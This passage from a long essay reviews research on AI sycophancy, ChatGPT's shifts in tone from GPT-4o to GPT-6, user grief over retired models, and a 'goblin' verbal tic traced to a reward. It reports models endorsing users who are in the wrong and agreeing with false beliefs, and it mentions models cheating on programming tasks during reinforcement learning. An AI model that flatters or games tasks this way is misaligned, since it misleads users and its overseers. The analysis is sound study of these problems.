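The users in OpenAI's trial were probably typical. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. They also sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The Decoder describes one post about someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

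Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to either endorse or criticise what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing model felt 25 percent more in the right than the others and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants who read endorsing replies felt 43 to 62 percent more in the right and were 21 to 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants in all three experiments rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, and in the live chat they were also 13 percent more inclined to use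 the endorsing model again.

People's judgments of the dispute depended on whether the reply took their side, which it could do in sober language. A friendly, human style made no significant difference. Stanford (2026) says in its summary of the research that users could not tell when a model was being overly agreeable. In one example, someone had pretended to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, and the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Perhaps people noticed the April update so quickly only because its praise was so crude.

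Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their experiments, which compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition. Some of the difference may therefore come from the effect of being criticised. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also raised questions about method in a letter to *Science*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers conceded that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison, because people use the same assistant as adviser, editor and neutral outsider.

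A follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral model. In it, 500 people chatted briefly with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

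The harms looked smaller when the sycophantic model was compared with a neutral one. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned to the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured somewhat different outcomes, but these results suggest that criticism accounted for part of the difference they found.

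More flattery does not always win more approval. In one of their user studies, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four personas. Participants rated the accuracy-first persona 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The accuracy-first persona also received the lowest satisfaction ratings of the four. But neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable.

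GPT-4o was also agreeable before April, but I don't think this is strong evidence against OpenAI's explanation, because a study with about fifty people per persona could easily miss a difference of a tenth of a point.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and training on their clicks can exploit a preference much too small for such a study to detect.

### Training models to be warmer

OpenAI had set out to improve GPT-4o's personality. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer manner alone makes a model less reliable. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the assistant's replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions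 with checkable answers about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the largest average rise on any of the four sets of questions was 8.6, in medicine. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test.

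Retraining a model on almost anything can damage it, so the researchers also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that the warmth probably caused the lost accuracy.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the proper control is training on the same conversations without rewriting them. When they trained three small models this way, the unaltered text did about as much harm as the warm version. The Llama model's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either. On a test of honesty under pressure, its score fell from 0.50 to 0.34 with the unaltered text, but only to 0.42 with the warm text.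 They attribute the declines to the mismatch between the old, rambling chats used for training and the short test questions.

Both findings may be right for the models tested. Shi and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which retraining can easily disrupt, whereas the cold control used larger ones. A second experiment by Shi and colleagues also found more harm from warmth than their title suggests. Training data matched to the tests removed most of the general damage, but uniformly warm replies still lowered the honesty scores of all three models, with Llama's falling from 0.50 to 0.27. All three scored higher on that test when trained with a tone suited to each subject instead. Warmth therefore seems fairly harmless where it suits the subject, but it seems to reduce honesty somewhat when applied to everything.

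Neither team reproduced what OpenAI did, because their main experiments trained models to imitate example replies, while OpenAI changed the rewards in reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues also did one preliminary reinforcement learning run, on a single small model, with a reward centred on empathy. The model became more empathetic, but also less honest and worse at recalling facts. This run is closer to OpenAI's case, but it rewarded empathy rather than users' approval. The experiments therefore make OpenAI's account more plausible but don't confirm it.

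Correcting for flattery can make models too cold. *FIGS* (2026) covers eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt, they were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made seven significantly more likely to withhold reassurance that the user deserved.

### What OpenAI intended

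In its first account, OpenAI said the update was meant to make ChatGPT's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective", and described the personality it had designed as useful, supportive and respectful. OpenAI wanted roughly a more agreeable assistant, but it did not intend the degree of flattery that resulted. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time, and it withdrew the update within days, although its own figures showed that users liked it.

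The flattery was therefore a side effect, although Willison called it a bug in ChatGPT's personality and the user who complained on OpenAI's forum called it manipulation. A company that wanted this much flattery would be unlikely to have removed it so fast, or to have published an account of how it overruled its own testers. However, nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's motives comes from OpenAI, and Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it brings users back.

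The rollback did not produce a neutral assistant either. For their follow-up, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used a GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024, five months before the update, and had to process its replies a second time to remove leftover validation. Many users valued some of that supportive manner, as OpenAI learned when it removed GPT-4o in August 2025.

The sycophancy may have been foreseeable even though it was unintended. In the letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes, Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences. OpenAI had discussed the risk before the launch, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

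## GPT-5's cooler tone and the removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, three months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, and a campaign formed on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

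OpenAI planned much of the difference in tone. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis and more thoughtful follow-ups. The company trained GPT-5 not to agree too much, using examples that would normally lead a model to do so. On prompts designed to elicit flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can also reduce users' satisfaction.

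OpenAI intended to make GPT-5 less flattering, but its stiffness was probably a side effect. In the same post, the company promised something like a "helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence", and later in August it conceded that people had found GPT-5 too formal.

### A new style, a missing model and a broken router

ChatGPT users that week could encounter GPT-5's new style, the removal of GPT-4o and a fault in the software that chose between models. They often complained about all three together, but each would have looked different to them.

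The new style showed in nearly every reply and did not go away. Someone who wrote about a bad day at work would get less reassurance and fewer emojis. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) mentions complaints on Reddit that GPT-5 lacked personality and that its replies were too short. One user on X told OpenAI not to bother with a smarter model, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". Others were pleased. A VICE writer who tests chatbots for work noticed "an immediate improvement" and liked that the assistant did not try to be a pal.

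Users could see that GPT-4o had been removed both in the menu, which no longer listed it, and in their old conversations. According to a copy of OpenAI's notes on Devicebase, ChatGPT automatically reopened GPT-4o chats in GPT-5. Someone who returned to a months-long conversation would find every earlier message in place, but the next reply would have a different manner. People could mind this even if they thought GPT-5 was excellent. In one post Lai collected, a person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

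GPT-5 in ChatGPT consisted of a quick model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for difficult ones, and a router that chose between them. The router failed on launch day. In a post of 8 August, reproduced in Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He did not explain further, but presumably the quick model was answering questions meant for the reasoning model. Users would have seen fast, confident, wrong answers to difficult questions, while small talk was unaffected. Paying users could still select the reasoning model manually, which should have avoided the problem.

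Usage limits could produce the same impression. Once people had used up their allowance, ChatGPT sent further questions to smaller "mini" versions of the models, and MacRumors reports that many reached the limits sooner than they expected. A heavy user might therefore notice GPT-5's answers getting worse during the day even though nothing was broken.

This makes the early complaints about GPT-5's intelligence hard to interpret. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts around model releases, paraphrases a user who had valued GPT-4o's sharp criticism of fiction. The user reported that GPT-5 twice made things up in one session and pretended to have read a story. Any of the models behind the GPT-5 label might have done that. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers reactions in Japanese and English, one commenter found the new version's reasoning weak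 and contradictory. Repairing the router might have satisfied that person, but not another commenter who had cried all morning over a lost "friend of my heart."

Users could have partly tested whether the router was to blame for a bad answer by asking the same hard question again a few days later. If the answer improved but the tone stayed brisk, the router had probably been the cause. The test was only partial because Altman announced on 8 August that OpenAI was also changing the point at which the router switched to the reasoning model, and OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users' own switches between models.

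### GPT-4o's return and a warmer GPT-5

In the same post, Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would monitor their usage before deciding how long to keep older models. He also doubled their GPT-5 limits and promised to show more clearly which model was answering. GPT-4o came back behind a setting labelled "show legacy models", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, and Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of its traits. One Reddit user, again in paraphrase, still thought GPT-5 was a disaster but found the world "semi-acceptable" now that the old models were available.

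Later in August OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone as well. In an announcement reproduced in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI said GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", and that internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy. It did not say whether it had changed the weights or the system prompt. The developer who started the thread was about to release a product built on GPT-5 and was exasperated that replies had started to include "Great question!"

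The restored GPT-4o did not answer every message from users who had selected it. On 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, the quick version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. From then on, ChatGPT would send conversations showing acute distress to that model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o or another model without reasoning. Someone who had kept GPT-4o for comfort could therefore get a reply from GPT-5 when acutely distressed, though ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI had a serious reason for this, since it had trained GPT-5 Instant with advice from mental health experts, but to the user GPT-4o might seem to have suddenly become cold.

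OpenAI's longer-term response was to let people choose the assistant's tone separately from the model. GPT-5 had launched with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. On 12 November 2025, the company released GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* describes the Instant version as "now warmer", although the model also had its own verbal tics. The update brought the presets Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). OpenAI later added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

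These settings did more for people who wanted a friendlier assistant than for people who wanted a particular one. For one user who had named the assistant Rui, a friendly preset on another model would be an imitation. Lai quotes the user's explanation, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought the model back because some Plus and Pro subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now included improvements shaped by their feedback, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but let business and education customers keep using it in their customised assistants until 3 April.

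The figure of 0.1 percent understates how common the attachment to GPT-4o was. OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, so the total presumably included many free users who could not choose it. Subscribers had to find it among the older models. ChatGPT also had a billion weekly users by August 2026, so 0.1 percent probably meant several hundred thousand people. They were still a tiny share of users, and OpenAI could reasonably prefer to focus on the models that nearly everyone used.

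Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again, partly because of the newer model's "comparatively cold personality". By then OpenAI had given notice, made the default warmer twice and offered a choice of tones, none of which it had done before removing GPT-4o in August. The renewed protest suggests that users objected to more than the abruptness of the first removal.

### Further adjustments, up to GPT-6

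OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone throughout 2026. Its release notes describe these changes to the models that handle everyday conversation:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
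| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy replies |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | More direct, with less formatting |

OpenAI made the default model more conversational in January and more measured less than three weeks later. Altman called the February update "Not a huge change", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. But a user who had just come to like the January tone could fairly complain that the model had become cooler while keeping the same name. OpenAI also kept moving conversations from one model to another. GPT-5.1, the first of the warmer successors, lasted four months in ChatGPT before OpenAI retired it on 11 March and continued its chats on newer models.

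On 10 January OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at its two lower settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It unintentionally reduced the time for the Extended setting too, and did not restore it until 4 February. A subscriber who used Extended for hard problems and said in late January that GPT-5.2 had become careless may well have been right.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) shows what the company meant by more direct answers. A cyclist in San Francisco asks whether they can ride to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older GPT-5.5 Instant answers probably yes, then covers rain, wind and temperature in bullet points, warns about sea mist and a clammy cotton shirt, and mentions dangerous surf. GPT-5.6 Sol answers yes, warns of a headwind and recommends a light layer. OpenAI chose the example and presented the second answer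 as better. It is better for someone in a hurry, but a person who enjoyed the digression about the shirt might describe the same change as the new model being curt.

The August update also gave quick and slow answers the same tone. Until then, the tone could change noticeably when a question triggered deeper reasoning, and OpenAI wanted slower answers to feel like the same model taking longer. On 14 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from quick answers to reasoning, except for safety. These subscribers no longer relied on the kind of automatic switching that had failed on GPT-5's first day.

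OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with notes that covered coding, research, computer use and long tasks, but not tone. On 7 October GPT-6 Sol became the chat model for paying users, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna followed for everyone else. ChatGPT could now mix text with diagrams and calculators and start answering while it was still thinking. OpenAI presented this as a new format, but a reply that appears in parts around a diagram will also read differently from a few paragraphs of prose. OpenAI put the next models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, into Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming, rather than into ordinary chat.

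Some people missed the warmth of GPT-4o, while others complained that its successors still flattered everyone. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* checked the complaint about flattery with five informal tests and came to a different conclusion.

### The #keep4o posts

Lai studied the first protest by collecting all the English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked it for themes. About 27 percent of the posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, with talk of friendship, grief or a soul. About 13 percent described depending on it for work, and 6 percent expressed both. Many people who relied on it for work had spent a long time learning its quirks and building routines around them. More than half of the posts fitted none of the researchers' themes.

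Lai also ran an automated search of the posts for phrases about losing a choice and for the language of rights, such as consent or having a say. Among posts that mentioned a lost choice, 27.7 percent also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Posts that mentioned a lost choice were only slightly more likely to use the language of grief, and chance could explain that difference. Lai concludes that the forced switch turned private disappointments into a collective protest.

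The numbers support this only weakly. The association depends largely on 31 posts with words like "forced", 16 of which also mentioned rights. In the 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly, mentions of rights were no more common than in the rest of the sample. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a model on them is already close to making a claim about rights, so the two word lists partly measure the same thing. Lai warns that the data show an association, not a cause, and that people who post for an audience may exaggerate their grief. People who liked GPT-5 also had no reason to use the hashtag.

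*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyses a much larger set, about 57,400 posts from the movement. Roughly 15 percent concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15 percent concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

### Replika and the question of identity

An earlier case involved Replika, an app that people used specifically for companionship. On 3 February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company removed erotic roleplay from the app worldwide. A companion that had flirted the day before now answered, "let's change the subject." Users wrote of rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their original companions.

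*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Because people were posting more in general, the paper also compared proportions. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. The share did not rise after another Replika update in June 2023, so users were not simply hostile to updates.

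De Freitas and colleagues argue that users reacted this way because they felt that the original companion had gone and something else had taken its place. The rise in negative posts could also reflect anger at losing erotic roleplay, a paid feature. But that does not easily account for users on the free plan, who had never had access to it and still reported that their companions' personalities had changed.

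A survey of 120 Replika users helps to distinguish grief from ordinary annoyance. They imagined losing various things for ever and rated their reactions out of 100. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app (75 for each), but to mourn Replika more than anything else on the list except a pet. In another survey, 101 users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only close relatives ranked higher. Both groups came from Replika's online communities, which attract devoted users, and roughly half of Replika's users treat the companion as a romantic partner. Most people who ask ChatGPT for things like recipes have no such relationship with it, so these results may not apply to them.

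The explanation still fits the GPT-5 launch well. De Freitas and colleagues draw on earlier psychological research, which found that people rely more on moral character and personality than on memory when judging whether someone is still the same person. They expected a companion that suddenly became colder to seem like a different individual too. When ChatGPT reopened an old conversation in GPT-5, the memories remained but the personality had changed, which closely matches the student's image of a dead friend's skin.

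Identity in this sense depends little on the model's weights. Anyone who had used GPT-4o since its launch had already talked to several different models under that name. Apart from the flattering update of April 2025, none of these replacements had caused an outcry like the one in August. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) offers a possible reason, which is that people absorb small inconsistencies into their existing picture of a companion. They conclude that it has gone only when several of its most characteristic traits change together, and then they grieve and ask for it back. This is a proposal rather than a finding, though the paper cites a later study by De Freitas and colleagues that treats the GPT-5 launch as a second natural experiment, and an analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions that found an immediate rise in expressions of anxiety, stress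 and grief on Reddit.

### What users were right about

Users who said GPT-5 had a different character were correct, and OpenAI had said so the day it launched. Some users also lost a useful way of working. A novelist who had learned over a year how to get good criticism from GPT-4o had to start again with a model that responded differently, even if it scored higher on every test. OpenAI acknowledged this loss when it gave people more time to move their creative work.

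*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations, interprets #keep4o more sceptically, as grief over an attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". But the posts about disrupted work show that the two sometimes went together. People can also lose something they valued, and reasonably miss it, even if its replacement is more capable.

Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer replies that take their side, so some users who remembered GPT-4o as warm may have been remembering how often it agreed with them. OpenAI had good reason to reduce that flattery. With its "warmer" GPT-5, it tried to bring back the friendliness without the agreement, but the only evidence that this worked came from its own internal tests.

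Habit and loyalty to the name surely also played a part. Blind votes, in which people compare replies without knowing which model wrote them, can separate a liking for GPT-4o's style from loyalty to its name. The complaint about choice would stand even if GPT-5 had won every vote. Habit alone is a less convincing explanation for people who still used GPT-4o in February 2026, because they had had six months to try GPT-5 and two warmer successors. However, those who used GPT-4o every day had little chance to get used to another model.

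## How goblins spread through ChatGPT's metaphors

Soon after OpenAI launched the warmer GPT-5.1 in November 2025, some users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked how often the model used certain words and phrases, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 percent. ChatGPT used the creatures in metaphors and might, for example, call a spreadsheet error a little goblin in the formulas.

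OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company traced the habit to its training. The account is short but gives figures for most of its steps.

The first count showed a 175 percent rise in mentions of "goblin", but it was hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rate. If the word went from 4 in every 100,000 replies to 11, hardly any user would notice. A rising count also doesn't prove that a word is a tic, because more people might be asking about fantasy games. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", so someone has to look at how the model uses the word. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming, and the goblin mentions continued.

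### The Nerdy personality and its reward

Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users said the word appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo. This time OpenAI looked at which replies contained the word and found that many went to users who had chosen Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin".

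Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a ratio of 26.7. The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, a ratio of 0.34. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it.

OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is a fair inference, but the concentration in the Nerdy personality could have had causes other than training. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to puncture pretension with playful language, which might be enough to produce a few goblin metaphors. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk about fantasy games more than most. But neither explanation easily accounts for the rise from one model to the next, and OpenAI began to suspect the training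 that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

OpenAI used Codex to compare replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", so the topic could not explain a difference in score. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring replies with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

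OpenAI did not publish how many datasets there were or how large the difference was. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. Coin tosses would give a result at least that lopsided in the same direction about once in 75 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The comparison still doesn't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or the style around it. Replies that mentioned goblins were probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with "glitch" in the same replies and scored them again, but it reported no such test.

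### How the habit reached other replies

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from conversations without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 1 percent to 4 percent, the rate without it might have gone from 0.013 percent to 0.05 percent. Most people would still rarely see a goblin, though about four times as often as before.

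The same weights produce replies with and without the Nerdy prompt, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely after that prompt can also make them more likely after any other. The flattering GPT-4o update seems to have resulted from the combined effect of several scores, but OpenAI blamed the goblins on a single score that affected conversations it was never meant for.

The parallel rise is good evidence for transfer, though another cause acting on all the conversations, such as a second reward that favoured whimsy, would have produced the same rise. OpenAI could test for transfer directly with an ablation, by training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and counting how often it mentioned goblins. OpenAI did not report an ablation, and said only that the evidence taken together "suggests" transfer.

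Once the habit existed, the training data could reinforce it. The replies a model writes during reinforcement learning are called rollouts, and developers often reuse them as examples for a model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose goblins appear in one rollout in 1,000, and the reward raises this to five. Engineers keep the best-scoring rollouts as examples, and because replies with goblins score well, ten in every 1,000 examples contain one. A model that imitates those examples begins its own reinforcement learning with ten times as many goblins as its predecessor did. If the examples leave out the Nerdy instructions, the model also learns to use goblins in ordinary replies. A loop like this could sustain any phrase that scores well, perhaps including some that Claude often uses.

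OpenAI used this loop to explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even with Nerdy responses excluded from the comparison. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and never had a Nerdy option, but OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in its fine-tuning data. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

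The search makes the loop credible, but OpenAI did not say how many examples it found or how many came from earlier models. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone identified the cause, so it may have been trained with the Nerdy reward itself, even though users never got the personality. The loop would then be only part of the explanation.

### The repair in training and the line in Codex

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March. If ChatGPT then mentioned goblins to former Nerdy users as often as to everyone else, total mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. OpenAI did report a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The remaining third would have continued, because the model's weights had not changed.

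To remove the habit from later models, OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. Filtering by words alone also discards useful answers about Norse trolls or racing pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so someone needs to check the context.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's employees tested it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant. Gizmodo, which could not see why the instruction mattered so much, reported that it appeared twice in the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* rightly calls the instruction a workaround, because it left the model's weights unchanged, as did OpenAI's first response to the flattering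 GPT-4o. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who liked the goblins.

Users found the workaround instruction in the prompt after the release of GPT-5.5, and enough of them discussed it that OpenAI felt it had to explain, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). They could see from the prompt that OpenAI had a problem with goblins, but only the company had the training records that linked the problem to a reward.

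The goblins were a side effect, since OpenAI had wanted a playful personality and the reward apparently worked as designed.

### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI dates the habit from GPT-5.1 but allows that it may have started earlier. It must have existed in some form before then, because a 175 percent rise requires a starting level above zero. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "gremlin" in the blogger's own chat history, in a GPT-4o conversation of 23 November 2024 and then frequently in March and April 2025. The first "goblin" dates from 27 March 2025, probably also from GPT-4o, although that conversation would no longer load. GPT-5 used "gremlin" on 8 August, the day after its launch.

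One person's chats cannot show how common the words were. But ChatGPT did not offer a nerdy personality until August 2025, so a reward for that personality is unlikely to have caused the mentions of creatures in 2024. It more likely amplified a habit the models already had.

Ace Linguist suspects that the habit came from Tumblr, whose users like to call themselves goblins and "chaos gremlins", and from Reddit, where the slang has spread. In 2024, OpenAI arranged to train on Reddit posts, and it reportedly made a similar deal for Tumblr's. The blogger admits that this is a guess, but it is consistent with the chats, in which the creatures appeared in casual conversation and never in Codex, where the blogger always wrote in an authoritative tone.

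The goblin habit predates the post that some readers of OpenAI's account proposed as its origin. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, nicknamed the model "Research Goblin" because it would do an unreasonable amount of searching for any task. The post appeared in September 2025, more than five months after Ace Linguist's first goblin.

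OpenAI never explained why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures or how it calculated the score. Plausibly, the reward favoured playful language in general. Programmers have blamed gremlins for mysterious faults for decades, and a model that already used such words in casual chat could easily earn points by using them more, even if nobody rewarded goblins specifically. The glitch-for-goblin test would help check this too, because a reward for general playfulness should give the two versions similar scores.

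### Teaching small models to mention goblins

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a behaviour learned under one system prompt spreads to others, using goblins as one example. They collected thousands of replies that mentioned a goblin in response to ordinary questions. In one, a user asks the time in Perth and the assistant passes on ancient goblin wisdom about the sun and stars. They then trained small models to imitate such replies under various system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

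Under some prompts the habit hardly spread at all. In one experiment, the researchers trained models under persona prompts, either directly or after a first round of goblin training with no system prompt. The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three personas:

| Goblin training | Under the chosen persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
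| Under the persona only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| With no system prompt, then under the persona | 72.8 | 68.0 |

Much of the 68 percent was already present after the first round. The second round still added about 22 points under the other prompts, whereas the same persona training in a fresh model produced almost no goblins under those prompts. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the assistant that appears when no role is given, which also influences how the model behaves in other roles. They argue that if a habit is already part of the default, further training under a role is more likely to change what all the roles share.

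This could reconcile OpenAI's account with the older chats. If GPT-4o and its successors already mentioned goblins occasionally without the Nerdy prompt, a reward under that prompt would have been more likely to increase the habit everywhere. In a model that had never mentioned them, the habit might have remained limited to the Nerdy prompt.

However, the experiment differs from OpenAI's training in important ways. The models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters and learned by imitating replies that all contained goblins, while OpenAI rewarded an occasional word in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in a separate experiment on programming tasks, where cheating spread widely without any such preparation. A model trained under an ordinary programmer's prompt cheated in about half of its answers, even when told not to in the prompt.

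They also tested a remedy that could have left goblins in Nerdy's replies while reducing them elsewhere. During training, they penalised the model for departing from its original replies when it had no system prompt. One small model had learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", but it also mentioned them in 39.4 percent of its replies under other prompts. The penalty reduced this to 4.5 percent, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at around 60 percent.

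### Persona vectors

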